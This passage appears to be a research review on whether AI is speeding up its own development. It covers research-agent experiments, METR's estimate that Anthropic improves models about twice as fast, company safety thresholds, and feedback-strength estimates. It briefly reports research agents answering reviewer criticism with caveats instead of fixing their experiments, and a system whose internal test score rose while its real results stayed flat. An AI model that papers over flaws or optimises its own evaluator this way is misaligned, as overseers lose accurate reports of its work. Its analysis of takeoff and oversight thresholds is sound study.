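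The agents debugged rented machines, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. They handled all the engineering except for one bug in the harness, which people had to fix. In a survey beforehand, nine of the eleven collaborators who answered the relevant question expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

The original authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had started with sensible hypotheses but dropped them after small, weak tests. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. AI reviewers pointed out many of the problems, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning their experiments. A different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in much the same way when run on one of the questions.

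Two questions are a small sample. The graders knew that AI had written the papers and might have preferred their own approach, but the scores were so low that bias alone probably doesn't explain them. Newer models may do better, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test some of them.

The AI reviewers saw only bad papers from these agents, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked equally good. Mixing in the original authors' papers would be an easy way to test whether the reviewers can tell good papers from bad. If they can, models may already be better at judging research than at doing it, and a company could train a model to write papers that the reviewer accepts, then improve both together.

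Chen and colleagues cite a benchmark of 1,099 research proposals scored by human reviewers, on which twelve leading models consistently judged the proposals too optimistically. Training an agent to score well with such a model would probably make its proposals more persuasive without making them much sounder.

### Agents that redesign training algorithms

*AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2026) falls between a narrow target and an open question because people chose the goal but each agent decided what to change. It contains ten research codebases, each with its own method for training or modifying a model. An agent had four hours on one GPU to improve the method. The researchers then ran the agent's code from scratch for up to twelve hours and scored the resulting model on a test that the agent could not run.

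Chi and colleagues use a scale on which the original algorithm scores 0.1 and a perfect result scores 1. The average over 290 attempts was 0.166. The best system, built on Claude Opus 5, averaged 0.250, less than a fifth of the way from the original algorithm to a perfect result. In 124 of the 290 attempts, the agent made the algorithm worse. The scale is harsh because a perfect result is impossible on some tasks, such as predicting every next word of ordinary text with certainty.

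The kind of change the agents made may matter more than their average score. Of the 263 submissions that changed anything, 141 only adjusted settings such as training length, and these averaged 0.126. The other 122 changed the objective, the data or the learning rule, and averaged 0.226. With more reasoning effort, the share of submissions with these deeper changes rose from 8% to 64%.

Part of the shortfall may therefore come from what agents attempt, which better training or instructions could change quickly. The comparison doesn't prove this, since the more capable systems may also have been more likely to try deeper changes. The benchmark also ended after scoring each algorithm. No agent ran on a model trained with its own improvement, so even a large gain could not have affected the next attempt.

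### The missing experiment

Chen and colleagues' A-Evolve-Training system comes closest to connecting the generator, evaluator and research process. It handled the later stages of training for a 30-billion-parameter model over four rounds and several weeks, without human intervention. It proposed changes to the data and training, launched the runs and decided what to keep. Its final score on a public leaderboard was 0.86, compared with 0.87 for the best human entry.

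During the run, the system found that its internal test score was reaching record highs while its results on the outside target stayed flat. It then began to count a high internal score as evidence against a change, which usefully corrected both its evaluation and its research strategy. But people had set the objective and the range of changes it could make. The four rounds were also stages in developing one model, not four generations of AI researchers.

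No published experiment appears to couple the generator, evaluator and research process over several generations. In such an experiment, an AI system would propose changes, improve the tests used to select them, and choose and run the experiments. It would then train a successor that took over all of these jobs. Each generation would have the same computing power, and the researchers would measure progress on hidden tasks never used for training or selection.

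The experiment would need to separate gains in research ability from the rising difficulty of the research. Suppose the original system can improve the original model by 10 points in a week but can improve the successor by only 8, because the easy gains are gone. If the successor can improve a copy of itself by 9 points in a week, it is a better researcher than the original, but progress is still slowing. If it can improve the copy by 11, progress is speeding up. On a logarithmic scale, these results correspond to reproduction numbers of about 0.5 and 1.4.

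Parallel runs could each keep either the generator, the evaluator or the research process at its original version. If the full system sped up while all of these runs levelled off, coupling would be the likely cause. The experiment would need to run for many generations, because a gain that starts in one part can seem to fade before it grows, as in the three-component matrix.

The main obstacle is that the successor must be capable enough to do research. The models that Anthropic's agents trained in their main experiments had only a few billion parameters and could not have replaced Claude as the researcher. A university could repeatedly retrain a large open model instead, though this would be expensive. An AI company could run the experiment more easily, but it might not publish the result.

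### What coupling implies for takeoff

Coupled loops are the most able to speed themselves up, because progress in one part can remove a limit on another. A better evaluator gives the generator more to learn, and a better research process can replace a training method that has stopped working. A loop that levels off with a fixed evaluator or method might therefore start improving again if that part could improve too. For this reason, shrinking gains in bounded loops are only weak evidence against a fast takeoff.

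Coupled loops also have the least direct evidence behind them. Training generators and evaluators together has produced longer runs and better results, but no convincing case shows the gains growing from round to round. The experiments on the research process measured how well AI can do one project, and none measured whether the results of that project made the next one faster. These experiments can't rule out links strong enough for rapid acceleration or links too weak to sustain any.

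AI's judgement about open-ended research, the weakest part of the loop, is still poor, but Kirgis and colleagues point out that we don't know how much of AI development needs it. If most progress comes from improving measurable scores, the agents that beat human ideas on seven problems are the better guide to what will happen, and a coupled loop could speed up while people still choose the research questions. But if progress depends on finding new questions and recognising when an approach has failed, the two rejected papers are more informative, and human judgement will soon be the bottleneck as engineering gets faster.

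## Measured acceleration at AI companies

Nobody has published an experiment in which several generations of AI build their own successors. At AI companies, people stay in charge but use each model every day to help build the next. METR studied this process in detail at Anthropic and concluded in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 5, 2026) that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI was probably the main reason.

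### Access and the index

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews with employees and took no payment, though Anthropic gave them free use of its models. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes METR's list of the data Anthropic shared, which includes benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute, headcount, spending on AI agents, and records of how efficient Anthropic's algorithms had become. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

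The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It combines many benchmarks into one scale by estimating how hard each benchmark is and how capable each model is. Researchers can use it to track progress for years, whereas a single benchmark stops being useful once models solve nearly all of it.

Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have gained on this index at 1.9 times the earlier rate. In the Associated Press story *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani quote METR as saying that Anthropic seems to have made as much benchmark progress in the past year as in the two years before it.

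The estimate depends partly on models that outsiders have never used. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three, Models 2, 3 and 4, which finished training between July and October. Anthropic had put the speed-up at about 1.7 in its technical report for Haiku 5.5, and METR's figure is higher because it includes newer internal models. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at public models could have argued that Anthropic made one jump, with its Mythos model, and otherwise kept to its old pace.

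| Estimate | Pace compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Index, including unreleased models | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Index, under other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Index, with models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The confidence interval accounts for noise in the scores but not for the possibility that METR chose the wrong method. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports the wider range METR got by analysing the benchmarks in other ways. Most of these analyses still gave a result near 2, according to *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (Rodriguez), so the extremes deserve less weight than the middle. METR's overall judgement also draws on confidential evidence and applies only to well-specified tasks, and not everyone on its team agreed with it.

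These ranges don't account for uncertainty about how much ability an index point represents, which may vary along the scale. If a point near the top represents a smaller step in ability than a point lower down, the index overstates the acceleration. The index could also understate the acceleration. Rodriguez cites METR's observation that the rise in AI mathematics scores has not sped up much, even though AI has recently helped to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

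### Attributing the acceleration to AI

METR tentatively estimates that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration, which means 80% of the extra progress, not of all progress or all the work. At 1.9 times the old pace, Anthropic makes an extra 0.9 years of old progress each year. AI would account for about 0.7 of that, so without it the pace would be about 1.2 times the old one. On these figures, AI makes Anthropic's research about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise be, not counting any help AI was already giving before October 2025.

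METR reached the estimate mainly by elimination. It had considered a clear acceleration unlikely because research gets harder and progress depends on scaling up computing power, so some other input would have had to grow remarkably fast. It then looked for that input. Anthropic has kept increasing its training compute, but steady growth in compute only sustains the pace of progress. METR is confident that compute growth did not speed up enough to explain the change.

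According to Rodriguez, METR thinks a burst of hiring, a large new source of data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration, but that none of them explains well why it has lasted. METR does think causes other than AI played a large role in late 2025, so its 80% figure applies to October 2026 and would be lower for a year earlier.

The timing also suggests that AI helped cause the acceleration, but only weakly, because AI companies are always changing many other things too. The acceleration seems to begin in October 2025, around when Claude became able to write code for hours without help. One researcher told METR that the team had found very promising directions because people could give Claude ten ideas at once and see which worked.

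Anthropic's staff told METR that AI mostly assists people and rarely contributes on its own. METR saw signs that autonomous work would soon matter more. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarises METR as concluding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself. The acceleration so far has therefore come before the fully autonomous loop that many people mean by recursive self-improvement.

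### Why staff report much larger gains

In informal Slack polls, employees who used Anthropic's best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. A few months earlier, users of Mythos 5 had reported about half that gain. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), because people put little effort into their answers and one person's gain does not carry over to a whole company.

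Amdahl's law shows how both figures could be roughly right. If AI makes 40% of the work 6 times as fast and the rest stays the same, the whole goes 1.5 times as fast. If AI makes that 40% 12 times as fast, the whole goes about 1.58 times as fast. Employees could therefore truthfully report that AI's help had doubled while the company sped up by only about 5%.

People also tend to report gains in speed, but the value of their work is what matters. Someone who runs three experiments in the time one used to take has tripled their speed, but the two extra experiments were probably less worth running than the first. In a May survey, METR (2026) found a median self-reported gain of 3 times in speed but only 1.4 to 2 times in value. METR gave reasons to doubt that even these gains were so large.

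In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic said this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) nevertheless argued that, under standard economic assumptions, the increase implies that coding agents alone more than double a researcher's effective output, though others at METR disagreed.

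Kwa's argument depends on the assumption that a line of code is worth as much as before, which seems doubtful when a model writes the code and can produce any number of lines at little cost. Suppose research output rises with the cube root of the amount of code, so that eight times the code doubles the output. If padding and duplication make the new code worth only four times the old, output rises by a factor of only about 1.6.

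Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a stricter definition of a fourfold productivity gain. AI has made staff four times as productive if the company would be indifferent between keeping its AI and having no AI but technical staff who did everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. The author considered it very unlikely that Anthropic had reached this level with Mythos. By this standard, most reports of large gains probably describe particular tasks rather than the whole job.

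### What the redactions hide

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic could redact anything non-public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could state its main conclusions freely and disclose whether they depended on the redacted material. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

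Outsiders can therefore check some of METR's conclusions much better than others. They can compare the benchmark results with those of public models. Rodriguez reports that Tadepalli, whose model separates AI's efficiency from its capability, made this comparison hoping to cast doubt on METR's result and ended up convinced. Outsiders can't check the 80%, because they would need the records of algorithmic efficiency and of who or what produced each advance.

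The redactions also cover METR's analysis of bottlenecks. METR found no evidence that limits on algorithms, training compute, compute for experiments or data would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. But its understanding changed several times as it received more detail, and it has little confidence in this finding. Readers can't tell whether the judgment was close or METR found that all four limits were far off.

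Anthropic made the redactions because the information could help other AI developers speed up. McCandlish wrote that publishing exactly what drives the acceleration would risk giving others a roadmap and so make the dangers worse. This concern is reasonable, but it also means that companies will want to publish less of the evidence for recursive self-improvement as that evidence gets better.

METR's judgement deserves some weight even though the data behind it is confidential. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so the data changed their minds. Their conclusion is therefore more persuasive than it would be from people who had predicted it, though less persuasive than if the data were public.

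### Objections and replies

The philosopher Toby Ord thinks the index may reflect a single jump. Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier models, and larger runs usually bring a one-off gain. If 5 of this year's 19 points came from that jump, the underlying pace would be 14 points, or 1.4 times the old one. Ord's own analysis also gives about 1.4. METR's finding on training compute doesn't fully rule this out, because a company's total compute can grow steadily while one model gets an unusually large share of it.

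Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that the test scores were the main evidence Anthropic left unredacted, not METR's main reason for its conclusion. METR says the rest of the evidence made it take the doubling more seriously. This may well be true, but readers have to take the conclusion on trust where the public evidence is weakest. A better reply is that Anthropic's newer internal models continued to improve quickly after the jump. Even on Ord's reading, research would still be 40% faster than before.

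An unusually slow baseline would have much the same effect on the estimate. When METR included models from all developers, the speed-up fell from 1.9 to 1.4. One explanation is that the index understated Anthropic's earlier progress. If the old pace was 13.6 points a year instead of 10, the new pace of 19 points is only 1.4 times as fast. Alternatively, Anthropic may have tuned its models less closely to the benchmarks than its rivals did. METR could not rule out either explanation. A speed-up of 1.4 would still matter for self-improvement, but the feedback would be considerably weaker. If AI causes 80% of the increase, research is only about 1.3 times as fast as it would be without AI's help.

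The index mostly covers tasks with answers that are easy to check, and results on them may overstate what models can do in practice. According to METR's *Notes*, an earlier study found that software maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the code that AI agents wrote and that passed the tests on SWE-bench.

A constant overstatement would not affect the acceleration, though. If half of the successes were unusable last year and half are unusable now, the old and new rates shrink by the same factor. The objection matters only if the gap between tests and useful work has widened. It could easily have widened, since checkable tasks are the easiest to train on and companies have been training on more of them. The effect on AI research would depend on how much of it is checkable. In the experiments with research agents, AI did well when it had a score to optimise and badly on open questions.

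Models can also score higher when they use more computing power on each question, by reasoning for longer or making more attempts. METR's confident statement is about training compute, so it doesn't establish how much of the gain came from this extra computing per question. METR saw how much agents had spent on sample tasks and may have allowed for it. Using more compute per question would still make a system more capable, but a company could then generate fewer answers for its research with the same compute.

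Anthropic has a financial interest in an independent finding that the self-improvement loop already works, which is another reason for caution. On November 10, five days after METR's report, the company set terms for a share offering that would value it at up to about $1.02 trillion (Observer, *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey*, 2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as making "closing the loop" the core of the business plan.

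McCandlish replied that Anthropic had started the process earlier in the year and that METR was completely independent in forming its conclusions. METR is funded by donations and has a reputation to protect. Anthropic also had incentives in both directions, because its safety policy imposes new duties on it if the pace doubles. In August, it said publicly that the speed-up was less than twofold. The offering is a good reason to want to see the redacted evidence, but it isn't evidence for any particular number.

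### Other measures of automation

Anthropic also publishes an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads". In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, it put the share at under 1% in February and 26% in August. People still supervise the work that Claude leads. Anthropic used its own models to rate the tasks, so part of the rise could come from changes in how those models classify them.

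Progress sped up from October 2025, but four months later Claude was still leading almost none of the work. The early part of the acceleration must therefore have come from AI that assisted people, or from causes other than AI. This agrees with what METR heard in its interviews. Even now, the work that Claude leads could not explain the whole speed-up. If Claude did 26% of the original work instantly and nothing else changed, research would be only 1.35 times as fast.

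A rapid rise in the share of automated work can do little for speed at first. Under Amdahl's law, going from 0 to 26% automated raises the maximum speedup from 1x to 1.35x, while the same increase in share from 70% to 96% raises it from 3.3x to 25x. If Claude's share keeps rising, its effect on the pace of research could therefore grow much faster than the share does, provided that the last tasks are no harder to automate than the earlier ones. They probably are harder, since companies hand over the easiest work first.

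OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, posted on September 6, made a similar claim. By its own measurements, OpenAI had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. People still direct the system and set the research priorities. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed a person to step in. OpenAI is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

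How much an intern of this kind speeds up research depends on how much time people spend supervising and correcting it. The company saves almost all of the time if a person spends ten minutes correcting an eight-hour task, but it may save very little if the person has to follow the work closely to know when to step in. OpenAI's claim is about what the system can do, not how fast OpenAI now improves its models, so it isn't comparable with METR's estimate.

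Discoveries offer a way to check for acceleration that depends less on benchmarks, since they are results that people wanted for their own sake. In August, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR examined public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms for signs that language models had raised the rate of discovery. But discoveries in mathematics can multiply because more people try models on old problems, even if the models are improving no faster. New algorithms bear more directly on self-improvement, though companies tend to keep their best ones secret.

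### The lines companies have drawn

Anthropic's safety rules, the Responsible Scaling Policy, include a threshold for dramatically accelerated progress, which Rodriguez describes as the point where AI speeds up research enough to make two years of progress in one. By then, Anthropic plans to monitor everything that happens in its own AI development and to have security strong enough to stop the world's best-resourced hackers.

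A threshold based on pace would cover a large acceleration that came before AI could do all of the research, which a threshold based on full automation would miss. In a review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR objected that the company's argument overlooked this possibility. METR agreed that the risk from the models of the time was very low, but found the company's evidence for this inadequate. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for the automation of AI research among its policy changes.

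That August report led to a dispute over whether Anthropic had already crossed its line. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged a considerable speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2. It thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that the overall speed-up might plausibly have exceeded 2. METR calculated from Anthropic's figures that one of the leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

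In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. After reading the assessment and Anthropic's policy, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote that the company seemed to have already crossed that threshold.

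On November 5, McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where it stood against its policy. According to Rodriguez, the company then conceded in a filing for its share offering that it had crossed the line, based on both its current pace and what it expected from its next models. It added only that it was evaluating the implications. The remaining dispute is about when Anthropic crossed the line and whether it has the safeguards it had planned to have by then.

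Measurement can't settle the date when the pace reaches twice the old rate. Suppose the pace rose steadily from 1.5 to 2.5 times the old rate over a year. An error of 0.3 in the estimate would then move the crossing by nearly four months, and the confidence interval on METR's main estimate is wider than 0.3. A company with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8 can't honestly report that it is just below 2. It would do better to prepare for the threshold well before its central estimate gets there.

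The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets its levels differently. AI reaches the "High" level for self-improvement when, compared with 2024, it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant. It reaches "Critical" when it can fully automate AI research. Signs of this would be a research agent that surpasses human scientists, or models improving by a generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, with that pace kept up for several months.

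A fivefold pace is stronger evidence of automation than a twofold one. By Amdahl's law, people working at their old speed can still do half of the original work when a company doubles its pace, but at most a fifth when its pace is five times as fast. Requiring the pace to last several months also helps avoid mistaking one large training run for a lasting change, which is Ord's concern about Anthropic's benchmark evidence. But this requirement delays confirmation. In three months at the fivefold pace, a company would make as much progress as it used to make in more than a year.

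### A chosen point on a slope

Anthropic's threshold of twice the old pace does not mark a change in how the feedback works, because a company could reach it with a reproduction number above or below 1. A company could also double its pace without AI, by hiring enough people and buying enough chips. Anthropic excludes this case by counting only the effect of AI, but the result then depends on an attribution such as METR's 80%, which is harder to measure than the pace.

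OpenAI's "Critical" level comes closer to a real boundary, because with full automation, human work would no longer limit the speed of research. This level resembles what Ball calls strong recursion. But full automation wouldn't guarantee acceleration either, since research could get harder faster than the automated researchers improved.

A company could instead draw its line at a reproduction number of 1, where the dynamics do change. This seems worse in practice, because the number is very hard to measure and, in Burtsev's model, a company could pass 1 and see no important effect for decades. Safety teams mainly need to know how much time they have between one model and a more dangerous one, and doubling the pace halves that time, whatever the cause. Road speed limits are also chosen points on a continuum, and they are useful because drivers and police can both measure speed. A limit on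 the pace of AI research would need an equally good measure that outsiders could use too.

### A constant boost or a compounding one

The loop at Anthropic is persistent, since the company trains its improvements into models that its staff then use to build the next ones. It is not bounded, because people keep changing the tests and methods. It is also at least partly coupled, because better models speed up research and faster research produces better models sooner. People still connect the parts of the loop, and the public evidence doesn't establish whether better evaluators are adding to the effect. The evidence that this feedback exists is much stronger than the evidence on whether it is growing.

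One doubling of the pace is consistent with very different futures. In the table, three hypothetical companies all double their pace in the first year. After that, one stays at the new pace, one speeds up by 50% every year, and one slows by a fifth every year as research gets harder.

| Year | Constant boost | Compounding boost | Fading boost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
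| 2 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 4.5 | 1.3 |
| Total progress over three years, in years at the old pace | 6.0 | 9.5 | 4.9 |

At the end of the first year, the data from all three would be the same. A constant boost could easily arise in practice. For example, coding agents might become good enough to work for hours, and employees might spend a year learning to use them, after which everyone would have the benefit. Later models might help slightly more, but only enough to offset the increasing difficulty of the research.

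A rising pace implies a reproduction number above 1 only if resources stay constant, and Anthropic's were growing quickly. Observer reports that Anthropic's latest quarterly revenue was about 12 times that of a year earlier, and that the company has committed to $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure.

The 80% that METR attributes to AI could include some of this growth in resources. Suppose a company ran three times as many copies of an unchanged model on its research. Progress would speed up, and an evaluator would correctly attribute this to the use of AI. But the model would be no more capable than before, so the speed-up would come from spending, not from recursive gain, and would stop when the company ran out of money or chips to add. METR's estimate establishes at most that AI is an important input, and doesn't separate the effect of better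 AI from the effect of more AI.

METR saw some evidence that the acceleration was still increasing. A few of the growth rates it examined had risen recently, and it could not rule out much faster progress within six months. It also found no obvious obstacle to faster progress, which makes the boost somewhat less likely to fade over the next year. But the acceleration has lasted only about a year, long enough for a handful of major models and so very few development cycles.

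Another year of data would help most if the compounding is strong. Even with confidence intervals as wide as METR's, a company that doubled its pace again would be hard to confuse with one that stayed level. If the boost grew by only 10% a year, telling them apart would take several years. Anthropic's records of its spending on AI agents could shorten the wait by letting an evaluator compare how much research each successive model produced with the same amount of AI computing.

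## Estimates and forecasts of how strong the feedback is

Companies don't publish enough for outsiders to measure how much each new model adds to research, so researchers have estimated the strength of the feedback using the history of algorithms, the growth of staff and computing power, and surveys of people who use AI at work. The most sceptical estimate puts the loop at a tenth to a fifth of the strength it needs to sustain itself. In the most aggressive forecasts, AI takes over its own research within months.

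### Estimating r from past progress

In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson estimated r, the number of times software doubles for each doubling of research labour. They compared growth in the number of researchers with the rate of software improvement in several areas of machine learning and computer science.

This method calculates r by dividing the logarithm of the annual growth factor for algorithmic efficiency by the logarithm of the annual growth factor for staff numbers at leading AI companies. The result depends heavily on which growth estimates are used. Cunningham and colleagues list published estimates that algorithmic efficiency grows between 1.5-fold and tenfold a year, and cite estimates that staff numbers have doubled or tripled each year.

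| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | r if staff double every year | r if staff triple every year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (small models) | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 2.5-fold (largest models) | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| 3-fold | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| 10-fold (all stages of training) | 3.3 | 2.1 |

The first three rates cover only pretraining, the first stage of training a language model. Every rate comes from a serious attempt at measurement, yet the results in the table range from a clear fizzle to a strong explosion. Davidson and Houlden used almost the same range, 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2.

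Staff numbers are also a poor measure of research effort, because computing power grew too. The world's stock of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year, and in 2024 OpenAI used roughly 90% of its research compute for work other than final training runs. If experiments contributed half of past progress, doubling AI labour on a fixed stock of chips would bring about half as many doublings of software as we would expect from the historical record.

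Another weakness could push the estimate in the opposite direction. The data show what happens when a field adds more people of ordinary human ability, not when it adds researchers better than any human, who might make advances that no number of people could make in the same time.

In 2025, Davidson and Houlden used their ranges to estimate about a 60% chance that, once AI can do all AI research, better software would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year. They estimated about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years of progress into the same time.

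Full automation could also bring a large one-off speed-up, so the 60% is not the probability that r is above 1. Davidson and Houlden put that initial speed-up at 2 to 32 times the old pace of software progress, with a middle value of 8. If software used to supply half of all progress, an eightfold pace sustained for a year would bring four years of progress. A loop that was about to slow down could therefore still meet the three-year test. Ten years of progress in one is harder to reach without accelerating feedback, so the 20% is closer to an estimate for a true explosion.

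### Labour, compute and scale

These probabilities would fall if extra AI labour soon stopped helping because computing power was fixed. In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated how easily labour and compute can replace each other, using about ten years of data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They looked at how each company's mix of researchers and compute changed with the relative price of the two.

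Their first estimate of the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers was about 2.6. This means that when compute became 1% cheaper relative to researchers, companies used about 2.6% more of it per researcher. At that elasticity, a fixed stock of chips would never put a ceiling on research.

For their second estimate, Whitfill and Wu measured compute by the number of experiments it could run at the scale of the largest current models. Those experiments need more compute as the models grow, and the estimated elasticity was about zero. If that estimate is right, a software explosion would stall almost at once without more chips.

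The estimate that applies depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. The data also come from a period when companies were raising more money every year. A company that buys more compute because enthusiastic investors are funding it may appear to be replacing researchers with compute, even if it wanted more of both.

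In 2025, Hans Gundlach and colleagues studied how much algorithmic progress had depended on growing compute. An earlier estimate held that better algorithms had made training about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. By removing important innovations from small models one at a time, Gundlach and colleagues could account for less than a tenfold gain. The total was still less than a hundredfold after they added other innovations from the literature.

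Most of the missing gain came from the switch to the transformer, the design behind current language models. Its advantage over the older design grows with the amount of compute. Including this effect, Gundlach and colleagues could account for a gain of about 6,900-fold. Much of the progress that seemed to come from a steady flow of new ideas therefore came from one idea that became more valuable as training runs grew.

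If compute stopped growing, that kind of gain would stop too. AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips could still discover new designs that work best at large scale, and these would help immediately at the scale they already had. However, an r estimated from past progress would be too high for them, because some of that progress came from growing compute and needed no new research.

### A loop below the threshold

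Cunningham and colleagues combined several of these figures in a rough calculation in September 2026. They measured capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index and assumed that algorithmic efficiency and research effort had each tripled every year, which makes r equal to 1.

By their figures, tripling efficiency adds about 7 points to the index. For progress to continue at the same pace without more staff or chips, those 7 points would have to make AI useful enough to triple research effort again, so each point would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%. They estimated from engineers' reported gains that each point had added only about 9% since coding agents arrived.

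If each point increases research effort by 9%, 7 points nearly double it instead of tripling it. The loop's reproduction number would then be about 0.6. This would be strong feedback for most technologies, but progress would still slow if companies stopped adding people and chips.

Reasonable changes to the inputs would reverse the result. If efficiency across all stages of training grew tenfold a year and nothing else changed, r would be 2.1 and the reproduction number about 1.2. But tenfold growth doesn't fit well with the rest of the calculation, because combined with the usual growth in training compute, it would predict a gain of about 25 index points a year. That is more than the 19 Anthropic gained on its own version of the index, even after its progress sped up.

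Research effort may also have grown more than threefold. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had risen 100-fold in six months. If effort had grown fivefold a year while efficiency tripled, the reproduction number would be only about 0.4.

The 9% is the least certain input because it relies on engineers' reports of their own productivity. It is also an average over a period when the return was probably rising, so the latest models may add more than 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues described their calibration in July as very loose and said they could not rule out a long, rapid acceleration. With errors this large, a result of 0.6 is better evidence that the loop is within a factor of two or three of the threshold than that the loop is below the threshold.

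### Naam's case for a much weaker loop

Ramez Naam, a futurist and science fiction author, argued in September 2026 that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. This corresponds to a reproduction number of 0.1 to 0.2, about a sixth to a third of the number implied by Cunningham and colleagues' calculation.

A number this low can result from several modest losses. Naam, in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, writes that improving AI runs into diminishing returns at every step. Suppose, for illustration, that each step passes on half of the percentage gain from the one before. Then 1% more research makes algorithms 0.5% better, which makes the model 0.25% more capable, which adds 0.125% to research. The overall ratio is 0.125, which is within his range. If each step passed on 90%, the ratio would be 0.73.

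The argument therefore depends on treating the steps as separate losses and assuming that the returns measured so far will persist. Naam expects AI to eventually improve itself autonomously but thinks full autonomy would not remove the diminishing returns. Forethought's r model has fewer steps where losses can occur, because it measures software by AI's research output. Once AI does all the research, the outcome in that model depends only on how much harder the next doubling is.

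The two views differ partly on the value of parallel work. Naam argues that running more agents at once solves many problems faster but helps much less with harder ones, where the gains may level off completely. Even if he is right, extra agents would help a lot in a field that advances mainly by trying many ordinary ideas. But if progress depends on a few difficult insights, models that count extra copies as extra researchers will overstate the feedback.

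Naam's most direct evidence comes from inside AI companies. Naam reads OpenAI's September data as showing that its models, working without help, completed only 86% of research tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. In November, Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* reported that AI succeeded without help 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and, after an adjustment for flawed tasks, about 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on benchmarks gave task lengths 33 to 41 times greater.

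A fixed gap of this size would delay automation without changing its pace. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 20 months if task length doubles every four months. Naam's more important claim is that the gap is widening, because the length of tasks OpenAI's models could handle grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmarks predicted.

The company data probably understate AI's effect on the pace of research. A task counts against the model if a researcher has to step in, even if a minute of help saves three hours of work. People also tend to delegate harder work as models improve, which can hold the success rate down even as the models become more useful. But the data are good evidence against full autonomy in the near future, since a project that runs for months without people would have to get through thousands of such tasks.

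### What METR's finding does to Naam's estimate

METR estimated in November that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast, mostly because of AI. This conflicts directly with Naam's claim in September that AI progress showed no sign of accelerating, which Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* lists as one of Naam's four main arguments.

The conflict with his estimate of the feedback is less direct. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates from METR's figures that AI has raised the pace of progress to 1.7 times what it was. If better algorithms used to supply half of Anthropic's progress and AI has sped up only that half, algorithms must now be improving 2.4 times as fast as before. If this speedup built up over the 19 index points Anthropic gained in a year, each point added about 4.6% to the pace of algorithmic research.

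We can compare this with how much harder research gets. If doubling research effort doubles the pace of progress (L = 1), Cunningham and colleagues' figures imply that each index point gained from better algorithms makes further algorithmic progress about 15% harder. The reproduction number would then be 4.6 divided by 15, or 0.3. If L is 0.5, each point makes progress about 8% harder and the number is 0.6. At Davidson and Houlden's median L of 0.3, the number is about 1.

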